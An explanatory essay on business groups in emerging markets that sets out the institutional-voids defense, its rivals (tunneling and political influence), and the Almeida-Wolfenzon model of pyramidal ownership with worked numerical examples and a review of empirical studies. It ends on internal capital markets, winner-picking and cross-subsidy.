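# Business groups as responses to institutional voids in emerging markets

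## What business groups are and what the institutional-voids defense claims

A business group is a set of legally separate firms, usually in several industries, that act together under common control, most often by a family. Examples include Samsung and Hyundai in South Korea, Birla in India and Astra International in Indonesia. Koreans call such groups chaebol, Latin Americans grupos económicos, and Indians business houses. Firms in a group are called affiliates, and all others are called stand-alone firms. Groups account for more than half of national output in some emerging markets, according to *Business groups reconsidered* (Carney, Estrin and colleagues, 2017).

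Economists disagree about why business groups exist. One defense is that they make up for institutional voids, which are missing or weak institutions that markets rely on, such as credit rating, audited accounts, business schools or courts that enforce contracts. On this view, a group supplies its own affiliates with capital, managers or trust when outsiders cannot. Critics think groups mostly enrich the people who control them, at the expense of other shareholders or the public.

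Unlike a conglomerate, a business group is made up of legally separate firms. A conglomerate is one firm with many divisions, so each shareholder owns the same fraction of every division. In a group, each affiliate can have its own outside shareholders, and the family can own most of one affiliate and very little of another.

Scholars define business groups differently. Some require a group's firms to operate in unrelated industries. Dau, Morck and Yeung (2021), in *Business groups and the study of international business*, object that this rule excludes the Insull and Van Sweringen groups, whose alleged misdeeds led to the American reforms that eliminated large groups. Legal independence is also an unreliable test. German law makes affiliates liable for each other's obligations, while an American property company that incorporates every building separately isn't considered a group. Dau and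 colleagues define a group as private-sector firms under common control with different, possibly overlapping, sets of owners. Their definition excludes state-controlled groups, which are very important in China and Russia.

### Control with little ownership

Owning shares usually gives a person both control rights and cash-flow rights. Control rights are the power to decide what a firm does, and researchers usually measure them by votes. Cash-flow rights are the share of a firm's profits and losses that an owner bears. The wedge is the gap between a controller's control rights and cash-flow rights in a firm. The standard way to create a wedge is a pyramid, a chain in which a family controls one firm, which controls a second, and so on.

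Suppose a family owns 50% of firm A, A owns 50% of firm B, and half the votes are enough for control (strictly, the family would need one more share or passive co-owners). The family chooses A's directors, who vote A's shares in B, so the family controls B. If B pays out $100 of profit, A receives $50, and if A pays out all of that, the family receives $25. The family therefore holds 25% of the cash-flow rights in B (0.5 × 0.5) but controls 50% of the votes. The difference, called the wedge, is 25 percentage points.

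If B owns half of another firm, C, the family still decides everything, but its cash-flow rights in C fall to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, and the wedge widens to 37.5 percentage points. The other 87.5% of C's profit goes to outsiders at one level or another. Outsiders who own shares in an affiliate but do not control it are called minority shareholders, a term that is a little misleading because their combined stake is so large.

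If each owner in the chain holds a fraction *s* of the firm below, the family's cash-flow rights at level *n* are *s* to the power *n*, which falls very fast when stakes are small. Dau and colleagues report that Statistics Canada infers control from a 20% stake. With 20% at every link, the family would bear 4% of gains and losses at the second level and 0.8% at the third.

A family needs little of its own money to control firms this way. If B needs $100 million of equity, A puts in $50 million and can raise half of that from its own outside shareholders, so the family puts up $25 million. To control a third-level firm with the same amount of equity, the family would need $12.5 million.

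Not every group is a pyramid. In a horizontal structure, the family owns its shares in each firm directly, so if every share carries one vote, there is no wedge between ownership and control. Several South Korean groups are closer to webs, in which affiliates hold small stakes in each other that add up to control of them all. *Business Groups in Emerging Markets* (Khanna and Yafeh 2015), a survey first published in 2007, collects the available estimates. Fewer than half of the group firms in Chile have pyramidal ties, and perhaps half of the groups in Thailand are pyramids. In continental Europe, family firms far more often create a wedge by issuing two classes of shares with different voting power. Samsung combines a pyramid with cross-shareholdings.

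### How common groups are

Khanna and Yafeh also counted group affiliates in samples of firms from twelve emerging markets, using sources within each country to identify them. Six of the twelve markets appear below, with percentages calculated from the counts.

| Country | Years | Firms sampled | Affiliates | Share | Median affiliate's size relative to median stand-alone firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
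| Chile | 1989–96 | 225 | 50 | 22% | 18.7 times |
| Philippines | 1992–97 | 148 | 37 | 25% | 3.4 times |
| India | 1990–97 | 5,446 | 1,821 | 33% | 4.4 times |
| South Korea | 1991–95 | 427 | 218 | 51% | 3.9 times |
| Thailand | 1992–97 | 415 | 258 | 62% | 2.3 times |
| Indonesia | 1993–95 | 236 | 153 | 65% | 2.8 times |

Relative size, in the last column, matters as much as the share of firms. Affiliates were only a fifth of the Chilean sample, but the typical one had almost nineteen times the assets of the typical stand-alone firm, so the share badly understates the weight of groups there. The data are from the 1990s, and the samples differ in size and coverage. They show that groups were common and their affiliates large, but they are a poor basis for ranking countries and don't show how common groups are now.

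### From Leff to "institutional voids"

The defense predates the term "institutional voids." Economists after the Second World War feared that poor countries would stagnate for lack of entrepreneurs. Leff (1979), in *Entrepreneurship and Economic Development*, observed that output in developing market economies had instead grown by 4.6% a year in the 1950s and 5.7% a year from 1960 to 1973, and that manufacturing had grown even faster.

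Nathaniel Leff, an economist at Columbia University, argued that the textbook entrepreneur was the wrong model for developing countries because it took a working capital market for granted. Nicholas Kaldor had excluded risk-bearing from the entrepreneur's job because a joint-stock company can spread risk over many shareholders, and Joseph Schumpeter had imagined an entrepreneur who only has to persuade a banker. Without a working capital market, Leff wrote, the entrepreneur "must be his own banker", and must also open channels for supplies and sales that markets in a richer country would routinely provide. So bad capital markets can't explain a lack of entrepreneurs in a developing country, since getting around them is part of an entrepreneur's job there.

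A year earlier, Leff (1978) wrote about what he called "the economic groups" in *Industrial Organization and Entrepreneurship in the Developing Countries*. Carney and colleagues credit that paper with recognizing that groups can overcome shortages of credit and of managerial and entrepreneurial talent. A family can use the profits and trusted people from its first firm to start a second.

Tarun Khanna and Krishna Palepu of Harvard Business School turned the idea into management advice in "Why Focused Strategies May Be Wrong for Emerging Markets", which the *Harvard Business Review* published in 1997. The article challenged the prevailing view in the United States that a company should stick to what it does best. American data seemed to support that view, since diversified firms there tended to be worth less than focused ones. But a firm can stay focused only if it can buy everything else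 it needs from someone reliable. Khanna, Palepu and Sinha (2005), in *Strategies That Fit Emerging Markets*, recall that the 1997 article coined the phrase "institutional voids" for the absence of specialized intermediaries, regulatory systems and means of enforcing contracts.

The 2005 article advises foreign multinationals, which encounter the voids as newcomers. According to the argument, a local group can do for itself the work that each missing institution would have done.

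Capital is the most obvious case. Khanna and colleagues find few reliable credit-rating agencies, investment analysts, merchant bankers or venture capital firms in developing countries. Khanna and Palepu (2000) recount in *Emerging Market Business Groups, Foreign Intermediaries, and Corporate Governance* that an official Indian committee admitted in December 1991 that the country's lenders had not monitored their loans for decades. Government policy was to lend as much as possible to industry, and state-run lenders often had instructions to side with management in disputes. Even in 1994, companies published results only every half-year, and groups did not publish consolidated accounts. Outside investors had little chance of telling a good firm from a bad one. A family that controls both a firm with cash and a firm that needs it has less of this problem. It can use an internal capital market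 instead, moving money between affiliates as it sees fit. Some groups also acquire a bank, as Astra began to do in the 1970s while expanding its car assembly lines.

Labor markets in emerging markets often lack reliable certification. Indian companies sprang up to train people for call-center jobs, but no organization rated the training, so employers could not tell a good certificate from a worthless one. Search firms were few and concentrated on top executives. A business group can create an internal labor market by training people itself and moving them to where it needs them. Hyundai, for instance, set up a training center for technical staff from across the group.

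Buyers face a similar difficulty. Few emerging markets have an independent magazine that tests products, as *Consumer Reports* does in the United States, or consumer courts for customers who have been cheated. A business group offers its name as a substitute. If the same family name is on steel, soap and insurance policies, a scandal in one business hurts the others, so customers may take the name as a guarantee for a product they have never tried.

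When courts do little to enforce contracts, a supplier may not deliver or a customer may not pay. Group affiliates can trade with each other instead, since they expect to do business together for years and answer to the same controller. Khanna and Yafeh cite Russia in the early 1990s, where weak contract enforcement may have prompted the rise of groups that combined banks with industrial firms.

Regulation is an awkward item on the list of institutional voids because India had too little of one kind and too much of another. By 1994, India's new securities regulator had found that it had too little power to police violations. In 1995, a rigged share price at a single company, MS Shoes, set off events that closed the Bombay Stock Exchange for three days. A group's own reputation for fair dealing can stand in for a weak regulator. But before 1991, Indian entrepreneurs also needed a government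 permit for many kinds of business, and prominent firms kept "industrial embassies" in the capital to look after their interests. One office that knows how to get permits provides a real service to twenty affiliates and costs less than twenty offices. It is also a lobbying operation, so the defense and its critics are describing the same work.

### The trouble with the word "void"

In *Institutional Voids and Organization Studies* (2019), Joel Bothello, Robert Nason and Gerhard Schnyder objected to the term "institutional void". They argued that calling a place a void measures it against Western institutions and treats whatever else is there as nothing. Kinship, community lending and local reputation also govern exchange, but a researcher who looks only for institutions such as rating agencies will miss them.

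The texts partly support the criticism. Khanna, Palepu and Sinha identify many voids by naming something that Americans or Europeans have, and their remark that the West took decades to fill its voids makes it sound as if other countries are following the same path later.

Defenders can reply that voids are defined by function. In an interview with the Indian newspaper DNA, Khanna described a void as the rudimentary state of the mechanisms that bring buyers and sellers together, which leaves them unable to find or trust each other. On that reading, a lending circle that screens borrowers well fills the void for its members without a rating agency like Standard & Poor's. Khanna (2014), in *Entrepreneurship in Emerging Markets*, also asks researchers for more "contextual intelligence" about voids, though he still calls them socially costly.

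The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it makes institutional voids harder to identify. It is much harder to observe whether buyers and sellers trust each other than to count missing rating agencies. A researcher who infers the void from the presence of business groups has already assumed that groups are a response to voids.

### Two rival explanations

One alternative explanation is that groups serve to extract value from minority shareholders. If the family in the pyramid above moves $100 from firm C to firm A, say by having C overpay for A's goods, it loses $12.50 through its stake in C and gains $50 through its stake in A. The family is $37.50 better off, although the group as a whole has earned nothing. Economists call this tunneling, which means moving value out of firms where the controller has low cash-flow rights to places where it keeps more. On this view, the features that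 defenders praise help the family extract value. The family collects money by moving it between affiliates, complicated structures and thin accounts keep outsiders from noticing, and interlocking shareholdings keep a hostile buyer from ending the practice. In their Indian study, Khanna and Palepu themselves list opacity and protection from takeover among the reasons to expect weak outside monitoring of groups.

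The other alternative explanation is that groups benefit from political influence and market power. Lobbying has economies of scale, so a large group wins licenses, cheap loans and protection from imports more easily than a small firm does. Khanna and Palepu report accusations that some Indian entrepreneurs used political influence to keep others from getting finance. According to Khanna and Yafeh, Astra's chief executive told interviewers that his group bought up stages of its supply chain to gain monopoly power, not because contracts were unreliable. Carney and colleagues cite a 1979 article in which Leff worried that groups entrench monopoly. In the strongest versions of the argument, the controlling families become powerful enough to keep institutions weak, and do so because weak institutions made them rich.

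Fashion has partly influenced which explanation researchers prefer. Khanna and Yafeh noticed in their review of the literature on South Korea that early studies praised centralized control while the economy was doing well, and later studies treated it as a weakness.

### What the defense predicts

If groups fill institutional voids, they should be more common where market institutions are weak, and their affiliates there should do better than comparable stand-alone firms. Researchers call the difference in profitability or market value a group premium if it favors affiliates and a group discount if it does not. The premium should shrink as institutions improve, because running a large group has costs and the services it provides become available elsewhere. In a 1999 passage quoted by Carney and colleagues, Khanna and Palepu concluded that governments should build market institutions and that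 the dismantling of groups will "follow naturally once these institutions are in place".

The first prediction, that groups should be more common where institutions are weak, barely helps us choose between the explanations. Extraction is easiest where the law protects minority shareholders badly, so the tunneling account also implies this, at least for pyramids. So does the political account, since favors are easier to get from a government that few people can check. And if powerful families hold back financial development, groups cause the voids.

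A premium is better evidence, but it is also ambiguous, because a firm with a protected market can be profitable without being efficient. Even a premium that fades after reform doesn't show which explanation is right. Reforms such as India's in 1991 removed permits and opened markets at about the same time as they improved financial regulation, so groups that filled institutional voids and groups that relied on political favors would both lose their advantage. Khanna and Yafeh suggest a sharper test. A group that exists mainly to move capital should shrink when financial markets develop, while a group with some other purpose should not. They found little research of this kind.

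The accounts differ most clearly in their long-run predictions. If groups only fill voids, they should loosen and eventually dissolve as the voids close, whereas entrenched groups should persist and resist the reforms that would make them unnecessary.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Defenses of business groups often fail to distinguish three claims: that diversification helps, that common control of separate firms helps, and that a large gap between the controlling owner's voting rights and cash-flow rights helps. Diversification could help even if common control doesn't, and common control could help even if a large gap doesn't.

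Diversification spreads risk and lets a business use scarce managers and money in several industries. A conglomerate can do this inside a single firm, so evidence that diversified businesses do well in poor countries is not by itself evidence that groups help. Khanna and Palepu (2000), in *The future of business groups in emerging markets*, partly separated the effects of diversification from those of group membership in Chile between 1988 and 1996. Unrelated diversification brought net benefits only to groups that were diversified beyond a certain threshold, and the threshold rose over the period. Affiliates also enjoyed sizable benefits that did not come from diversification, and these shrank over time.

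Khanna and Yafeh admit that it is unclear why diversified businesses in emerging markets so often take the form of groups, with separate firms under common control. One possible advantage is that limited liability allows the controller to let a failing affiliate go bankrupt without bankrupting the others. Most of the other reasons they offer are advantages to the controller, such as freedom from takeovers and from pressure by institutional investors. US history suggests that law matters too. Diversified groups were common in the United States until the mid-1930s, when President Roosevelt's tax policies led owners to merge them into conglomerates or spin off their subsidiaries.

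The list of voids gives the least support to the claim about the wedge. Hyundai's training center, a trusted name, and a habit of trading with sister firms would all work just as well if the family owned 90% of every affiliate. Defending a family that decides everything in firm C while bearing an eighth of the consequences requires an argument that C would otherwise not exist or would be worse. The most serious argument is that a family may be able to use all the profits of an established firm, including its minority shareholders' share, to start a new firm that outside investors would refuse to fund.

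## How a pyramid finances a firm that outside investors will not

Almeida and Wolfenzon (2006), in *A Theory of Pyramidal Ownership and Family Business Groups*, turned that argument into a formal model. The traditional explanation, which dates to at least the early 1930s, is that families build pyramids to get a wedge. Almeida and Wolfenzon doubted that this fully explains pyramids, because a family can also get a wedge by owning a firm directly and issuing shares with unequal votes (dual-class shares), yet pyramids are much more common around the world. In their model, a pyramid appeals to a family because it lets the family use cash that partly belongs to other people.

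### Two ways to pay for firm B

A family owns a fraction *a* of firm A, which holds cash of *c* from past profits. The family can start firm B, which costs *i* and will earn revenue of *r*. The interest rate is zero and *r* exceeds *i*, so B is worth building. The law lets the family sell shares without votes, so the family will control B however it raises the money.

The family controls B, so it can take a fraction *d* of B's revenue *r* for itself. Economists call this diversion, and it could be an inflated salary for a relative or a below-market sale to a company the family owns privately. The remaining revenue, (1 − *d*)*r*, is B's pledgeable income, the part that outside investors can count on receiving. Investors expect the diversion, so they will never pay more than this for B's shares. In the simplest version of the model, diversion wastes nothing, and the quality of investor protection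 limits how large *d* can be.

If the family owns B directly, A first pays out its cash as a dividend. The family receives *ac* and sells shares in B to raise the rest, so it can build B only if

*ac* + (1 − *d*)*r* ≥ *i*.

In a pyramid, A itself founds B and can spend all of its cash. The condition becomes

*c* + (1 − *d*)*r* ≥ *i*.

The pyramid can raise (1 − *a*)*c* more money, which is the part of A's cash that belongs to A's minority shareholders.

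The two structures also divide the proceeds differently. Under direct ownership, the family ends up with

*ac* + (*r* − *i*).

New investors in B pay what they will get back and no more, so the family keeps all the profit that B creates. In a pyramid, the family ends up with

*ac* + (*r* − *i*) − (1 − *a*)[(1 − *d*)*r* − *i*].

The term in square brackets is B's pledgeable income minus its cost, which is the profit on B after diversion. A's minority shareholders receive a fraction 1 − *a* of it. When the term is positive, a pyramid would force the family to share a profit it could have kept, so the family owns B directly. When the term is negative, the minority shareholders bear part of the loss while the family keeps everything it diverts, so the family prefers the pyramid. Families should therefore use pyramids for firms that cost a lot, earn little or operate where diversion is easy.

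### An example

Suppose the family owns half of A, and A has $40 million in cash. B costs $100 million and will earn $130 million, of which the family will divert half. Outside investors will therefore pay at most $65 million for B's shares. Under direct ownership, the family can add its $20 million dividend from A, but the total of $85 million is too little to open B. In a pyramid, A can add the full $40 million, which brings the total to $105 million and covers B's cost.

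After A puts in its $40 million, B still needs $60 million from new investors. They demand shares that will pay them $60 million of the $65 million of pledgeable income, or 92.3% of B's cash-flow rights. A keeps the other 7.7%, worth $5 million. The family diverts $65 million and receives half of A's $5 million, so it gets $67.5 million, compared with $20 million if nobody had built B. A's minority shareholders get $2.5 million instead of $20 million. B creates $30 million of value, but the family gains $47.5 million and the minority shareholders lose $17.5 million.

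The family now holds 3.8% of the cash-flow rights in B but makes all the decisions. It could not do this with ordinary shares. If A had to keep half of B's shares to keep half of the votes, it could sell only $32.5 million worth, and the total would come to $72.5 million. So the pyramid supplies the extra cash, and dual-class shares let the family keep control while selling nearly all of B.

The family's choice depends on how much it can divert. In the table below, everything else in the example stays the same, and amounts are in millions of dollars.

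| Share of revenue diverted | Most that outsiders will pay for B | Most the family can raise directly | Most a pyramid can raise | What the family does | Loss to A's minority shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 104 | 124 | 144 | Owns B directly | None |
| 30% | 91 | 111 | 131 | Builds a pyramid | 4.5 |
| 50% | 65 | 85 | 105 | Builds a pyramid | 17.5 |
| 60% | 52 | 72 | 92 | Does not build B | None |

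The case of 30% diversion is a problem for the defense. The family could pay for B without using anyone else's money, but it builds a pyramid anyway because that leaves it with $54.5 million, compared with $50 million under direct ownership. The extra $4.5 million comes from A's minority shareholders, who get nothing for it. With these numbers, the same thing happens whenever diversion is between about 23% and 38%. A pyramid can therefore fit the model even when the family could have financed everything alone.

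Internal capital also looks less benign in this model than in the work of Leff or of Khanna and Palepu, who stressed what a family knows and outsiders don't. Almeida and Wolfenzon assume that everyone knows everything about B. Outsiders refuse to fund it only because they expect the family to take half the revenue. A's minority shareholders would refuse for the same reason, but the family can use their cash without their consent.

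### A better owner who cannot raise the money

If an entrepreneur with no money ran B, it would earn $156 million, 20% more than under the family. But he would divert half of it, so outside investors could count on only $78 million, and he couldn't raise the $100 million he needs. The family therefore builds B and creates $30 million of value instead of the $56 million he would have created.

Firm A would not want to finance him either, because it would pay $100 million for shares worth $78 million. The family is willing to put A's money into its own version of B only because the family receives the diverted half.

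If better laws cut diversion to 20%, investors can count on $124.8 million from the entrepreneur, which is enough for him to raise the money for B. The model assumes that the more productive owner wins if he can pay, so he builds B and the family stays out. In this example, he can raise enough once diversion falls below about 36%. This model, too, therefore predicts that groups should matter less as institutions improve. It also implies that while institutions are weak, the group may hold firms that someone else would run better.

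The loss depends on the entrepreneur's talent being useful only when he is in charge. A family that could hire him to run B would get most of the benefit, and the model leaves this possibility out.

In the model, a group that exists only because the family has more money than its rivals must be a pyramid. The family would choose to own B directly only if B's pledgeable income covered its cost, and in that case a more productive entrepreneur could have raised the money himself. A horizontal structure can therefore arise only when the family is also the better owner.

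### The wedge as a by-product

In this model, the family wants B and sells as many shares as it must to finance it. The wedge between the family's control and its cash-flow rights is a by-product, whereas the traditional account treats it as the reason for building the pyramid. The family in the example holds 3.8% of B because it ran out of money, and it would have been just as content with a larger stake.

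In a richer version of the model, diversion is wasteful because the family has to disguise what it takes or do business on bad terms. A family with a larger stake in B diverts less, since more of the wasted money is its own. Investors pay less for shares when they expect more diversion, so the family loses from it and wants to keep as large a stake as it can afford. When a firm is hard to finance, A's cash replaces some of the share sales, so the family keeps a larger stake in a pyramid than it could under direct ownership. If a government banned the pyramid and the family still managed to build B, the family would own less of B and divert more.

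Even so, a simple comparison of pyramidal firms with other firms would find more diversion in the pyramids, because families put hard-to-finance firms there and own the others directly. Because of this selection effect, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the pyramids themselves.

If the wedge between control and cash-flow rights is only a by-product, some pyramids should have a small one. Almeida and Wolfenzon collected several examples from earlier research. In Chilean pyramids, controlling shareholders held an average of 57% of the cash-flow rights, which is more than they needed for control. In a German sample, Julian Franks and Colin Mayer found that 69% of the controlling shareholders in pyramids could have had the same control by holding their shares directly.

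Italian law lets a firm issue half of its capital as non-voting shares, so a family that owns a firm directly can control four euros of capital with one euro of its own. The De Benedetti group's pyramid raised that ratio to 10.33 and the Agnelli group's to 8.86, far more than dual-class shares alone would have allowed. The wedge between control and ownership may well explain why those two groups used pyramids. It can't explain the pyramids of the Berlusconi group, with a ratio of 3.66, or Pirelli, with a ratio of only 1.95, because their controllers could have had a larger wedge without one.

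### Why A's first shareholders might buy in

An investor who pays $20 million for half of A without foreseeing B, and ends up with $2.5 million, has good reason to complain. If investors foresee B, they will pay only $2.5 million for half of A. The family is the seller, so it then bears the cost of the pyramid before building it. This raises the question of why the family doesn't promise in A's charter never to build one.

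The family should sometimes promise not to build a pyramid, but that promise can keep it from building B when A's profits are uncertain. Suppose A costs $20 million to start and will earn either $20 million or $60 million, with equal odds, and the family has no money of its own. B is the same as before. If the charter bans pyramids, the family sells half of A to raise the $20 million. Even if A earns $60 million, the family's share is $30 million, and adding the $65 million from outsiders brings the total to $95 million, which is too little to build B.

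Suppose the charter allows pyramids instead. Investors know that in the good case A will use its $60 million to help found B and will be left with a stake worth $25 million. In the bad case there isn't enough money for B, so A pays out its $20 million. On average, A's shares are therefore worth $22.5 million in total, and the family has to sell eight-ninths of them to raise $20 million. The investors break even on average. The family's expected payoff is $35 million, compared with $20 million under the ban, and B opens half the time.

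This is the model's best case for a wedge. Nobody is cheated, B could not have existed otherwise, and the family has a tiny stake because that was the only way to pay for both firms. But the model requires investors to look far ahead. Italy's Pesenti family controlled Italcementi, founded in 1865, and began to acquire other firms in 1945. Almeida and Wolfenzon themselves think it unlikely that shareholders in 1865 foresaw a pyramid 80 years later.

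The case with uncertain profits also implies that families build pyramids gradually, adding firms after the existing ones have done well.

### When the family invests too much

So far B's size has been fixed. If the family can choose how much to invest, a pyramid gives it a reason to overinvest. Suppose the family owns half of A and diverts half of B's revenue, and the next dollar invested in B would bring in only 67 cents. The family diverts about 33 cents and receives half of the rest through A, for a total of about 50 cents. Its share of the cost is also 50 cents, so it will keep expanding B until the last dollar invested returns 67 cents. An owner who bore the whole cost would stop when the last dollar returned a dollar.

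A shortage of cash is the main limit on how much the family can waste. The pyramid in the first example could raise only $5 million more than B needed, so the family couldn't have wasted much. A family whose older firms are very rich doesn't face this limit. The financing defense therefore gets weaker as a group accumulates cash, and the groups with the most cash are often the ones people cite as successes.

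### Why not a conglomerate?

Firm A could also have built B as a division and sold more of A's shares to raise the missing $60 million. In the simple model, new investors would then take 92.3% of the combined firm's cash-flow rights, and the family would end up with the same $67.5 million. The basic argument therefore explains why the family spends A's cash, but not why B is a separate firm with its own shareholders.

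Almeida and Wolfenzon add a reason for the separation. Diversion may be harder in some firms than in others, perhaps because their industry is more transparent or their auditors are better. If diversion is harder in B than in A, the family does better to sell shares in B, because outsiders will pay more for shares in a firm from which the family can take less. Since transparency varies more between industries than within them, they expect the separate firms in a pyramid to operate in different industries, though they knew of no systematic evidence on this when they wrote.

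The proposed advantages of setting up a separate firm are that it has limited liability, its managers can have better incentives, and its share price provides information about how it is doing. But firms in a horizontal structure are also legally separate, so these advantages don't explain why a group would have its firms own one another in a chain.

In a later study, *Why Do Family Business Groups Expand by Creating New Public Firms?*, Masulis, Pham and Zein (2017) used data from 44 countries and found that groups first spend internal capital on projects that are hard to finance, then sell shares in them to the public. This support was easiest to see when the share sale let the family keep control and reduced the costs of running a conglomerate. A separate listing lets outsiders invest in the new project without buying into the family's other businesses. The link to family control suggests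 that groups also do this to serve the family's own interest.

### Which firms Korean families put in pyramids

Earlier studies had found that firms in pyramids were less profitable and often took this as a sign of tunneling. The selection effect offers a different explanation, that these firms were less profitable to begin with. Almeida, Park and colleagues (2010) tested it in *The structure and formation of business groups*, using data on 47 South Korean chaebol with 1,085 firms between 1998 and 2004. Korean regulators require large chaebol to report the owners of every affiliate, including unlisted ones, so the researchers could trace whole ownership chains. In the median affiliate, the family held 13% of the cash-flow rights, but the family and its other affiliates together had 68% of the votes.

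The most useful test involved firms that had just joined a chaebol. A group can't have affected a firm's profits in the year before it joined, so if those profits predict the firm's position in the group, the link must come from the family's choice of where to put it. Among the 163 new affiliates with the necessary data, less profitable firms started further from the family. A firm whose profitability was one standard deviation lower started 0.18 steps further down the pyramid, in groups where the median firm was about two steps from the family. The result held when the researchers left out 16 firms that had come from other chaebol.

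The study also found no signs of tunneling. New affiliates placed in pyramids did not become less profitable between the year before they joined and the year after. Dividends had no clear relationship with a firm's position in the group. These results are decent evidence that families choose weaker firms for pyramids, although 0.18 steps is a modest effect. They are weaker evidence that tunneling is rare, because one year is a short time for it to appear and affiliates can move value between them in many ways.

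The evidence was weaker for a second part of the theory. Firms with few assets to offer as collateral should also have trouble raising money, so families should put them in pyramids too. Most of the estimates were in the predicted direction, but almost none were statistically significant.

Chaebol paid an average of 1.54 times the book value of equity for the affiliates they acquired, and they tended to put the more expensive ones in pyramids. Almeida and colleagues treat a high price as a sign of a poor deal whose cost the family wants to share, but it can also mean that a firm has good prospects. The link between price and pyramids held only weakly after the researchers adjusted for investment and industry, and the sample had 108 firms.

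Investors seem to have expected such deals. In each chaebol, the family controls the other firms through a few central ones, which correspond to firm A. The researchers measured a firm's centrality by how far the family's control of the other affiliates would fall on average if that firm's shareholdings disappeared. Among listed affiliates, a highly central firm had a Tobin's Q (the ratio of market value to the book value of assets) 4.5% to 6.5% lower than a firm with no such role, and the discount was larger for central firms that had made more acquisitions. This fits the model, since investors should pay less for A if they expect it to finance the next B. It also means that the financing advantage that defenders praise comes at the expense of A's shareholders.

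### Evidence from other countries

Masulis, Pham and Zein (2011), in *Family Business Groups around the World*, collected ownership data on 28,635 listed firms in 45 countries, mostly for 2002. They found 951 family groups with 3,007 listed firms, and about two-thirds of the groups were pyramids.

The researchers measured the supply of capital in each country by its savings, the shareholdings of its banks and investment funds, and its political stability. Family groups, especially pyramids, were more common where capital was scarce, even after adjusting for how well the law protected investors. They do not claim that scarce capital causes groups to form, since old and powerful groups may also shape a country's markets.

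Comparisons between firms in the same pyramid avoid some of this difficulty. Firms at the bottom were younger and riskier than those at the top, and they invested more. The stock market also valued them more highly relative to their assets, even though the family's cash-flow stake in them was smaller. This was especially true of firms that needed a lot of capital. If the wedge determined valuations, the bottom firms should have had the lowest. The pattern makes more sense if A's shareholders subsidized B, as they do in the model. Masulis and colleagues did not find the same differences in groups controlled by governments, financial institutions or widely held companies.

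Some of the study's findings fit the financing explanation less easily. A third of the family groups were horizontal, and in India and Pakistan about 60% were. According to the model, a family having more money than its rivals is not enough to explain a horizontal group. But the study counted only listed firms as links in a chain, so some of these groups may contain pyramids of unlisted firms.

The financing advantage also isn't confined to large groups. Bena and Ortiz-Molina (2013), in *Pyramidal ownership and the creation of new firms*, studied newly created firms and found that parent companies supplied money to those that needed large investments but could promise little to outside investors. This held in many countries, whether the parent belonged to a business group or to a smaller organization. A single parent company with spare cash can therefore provide this financing, so the finding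 gives no particular support to the idea that families need to control dozens of firms to do so.

There is good evidence that families use internal cash to fund firms that are hard to finance. But these studies cover only firms that exist, which leaves out projects that failed for lack of a rich parent company and entrepreneurs who would have built the same firms better. We can therefore only guess how many of the family-funded firms would not exist without that cash.

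### Does any of this justify the wedge?

The model justifies a wedge only if the family can't pay for B alone, no better owner can raise the money, and diversion is so easy that outsiders won't pay for B. Banning pyramids in such a country would keep B from being built. Making diversion harder would be better, because someone could then build B while owning more of it. This is a reason to tolerate the wedge while the law is weak, but not to protect it afterward.

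A more direct defense of the wedge between control and ownership is that it can make a family more trustworthy. Masulis and colleagues describe a model, published by Armando Gomes in 2000, in which a family that plans to sell more shares has a reason to treat its shareholders well now, since mistreating them would lower the price of the next sale. If the family can sell shares without losing control, it has more to sell and therefore more to lose from a bad reputation.

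The worldwide data don't support this view for every kind of wedge. Affiliates that used dual-class shares or cross-shareholdings were valued lower than other affiliates. Masulis and colleagues explain that these devices widen the wedge without bringing in money from elsewhere in the group. Investors apparently accept a small family stake more readily when a parent company's cash comes with it. But families choose which devices to use, and those that choose dual-class shares may have had weaker firms to begin with.

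## How groups move money between affiliates

In the pyramid above, firm A spent its cash once, to found firm B, but an established group routinely moves money between existing firms. Defenders of groups expect the money to reach affiliates with good projects that outsiders won't fund. Critics expect it to prop up affiliates that should shrink, or to go to the firms where the family owns the largest stake.

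### The channels, and who decides

The simplest channel is a loan from an affiliate with spare cash to one without. Trade credit also moves money between affiliates, but less visibly. A parts maker that lets another affiliate pay six months late is lending that affiliate money. In *The Very Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, Lee, Park and Shin (2005) list the thirty largest South Korean chaebol of 1996. In the median one, 14.9% of sales went to other affiliates, which left plenty of room for such credit.

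An affiliate can also buy new shares in another affiliate. The recipient never has to repay this money, and the family keeps control of the votes. Alternatively, an affiliate can guarantee another's bank debt, promising to repay it if the borrower defaults. No cash moves unless that happens, but the guarantor has taken on a risk, and if it charges no fee, its minority shareholders bear that risk without compensation.

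Dividends are a poor way to move money within a group because outside shareholders also receive their share. If firm A owns half of firm B, and B owns half of firm C, a $100 dividend from C brings A at most $25, while a loan from C to A would deliver the full $100. Dividends also move money only up the ownership chain.

Each affiliate's board formally approves its own loans and share purchases. In practice, according to Lee and colleagues, the founder of a chaebol usually chairs the core company and fills the other board seats with executives he has picked, and a central office oversees all the affiliates. The five largest chaebol also had a median of six financial firms each, such as insurers and credit-card companies. Lee and colleagues conclude that a Korean affiliate is much like a division of an American conglomerate, so theories about conglomerates are a reasonable place to start.

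### Winner-picking and cross-subsidy

Suppose a group has an electronics affiliate and a steel affiliate, each with $50 million in cash, and neither can borrow. Each could invest up to $100 million, but electronics would get back $1.30 for each dollar and steel only 80 cents. If they were stand-alone firms, electronics would invest its $50 million and make a profit of $15 million, while steel would do best to return its cash to its shareholders.

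A controller who moves steel's cash to electronics raises the profit to $30 million. Economists call this winner-picking, and Jeremy Stein gave the standard account of it in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (1997). In his theory, headquarters can create value even if it can't raise more money than the divisions could, because it knows the divisions well and has the authority to move money between them.

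A controller can also move the money the other way. If the steel firm invests both firms' cash, the $15 million profit becomes a $20 million loss. Such a transfer, from a strong affiliate to a weak one with poor prospects, is called a cross-subsidy.

Two theories explain why headquarters might give weak divisions too much money. Scharfstein and Stein (2000), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, blamed lobbying. The manager of a weak division gives up little by spending time on office politics, because his time produces little anyway. The chief executive has to buy his cooperation, and would rather do so with a bigger investment budget than with cash, because shareholders bear most of the cost of a bad investment. Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000), in *The Cost of Diversity*, assumed that managers choose their own projects and can't sign binding contracts about sharing the proceeds.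 When one division has much better prospects than another, the weaker one's manager may choose a project that protects his own share over one that is better for the company. Headquarters therefore gives the weaker division extra money to narrow the gap. In this theory, waste grows with the differences between divisions, and those same differences make winner-picking valuable.

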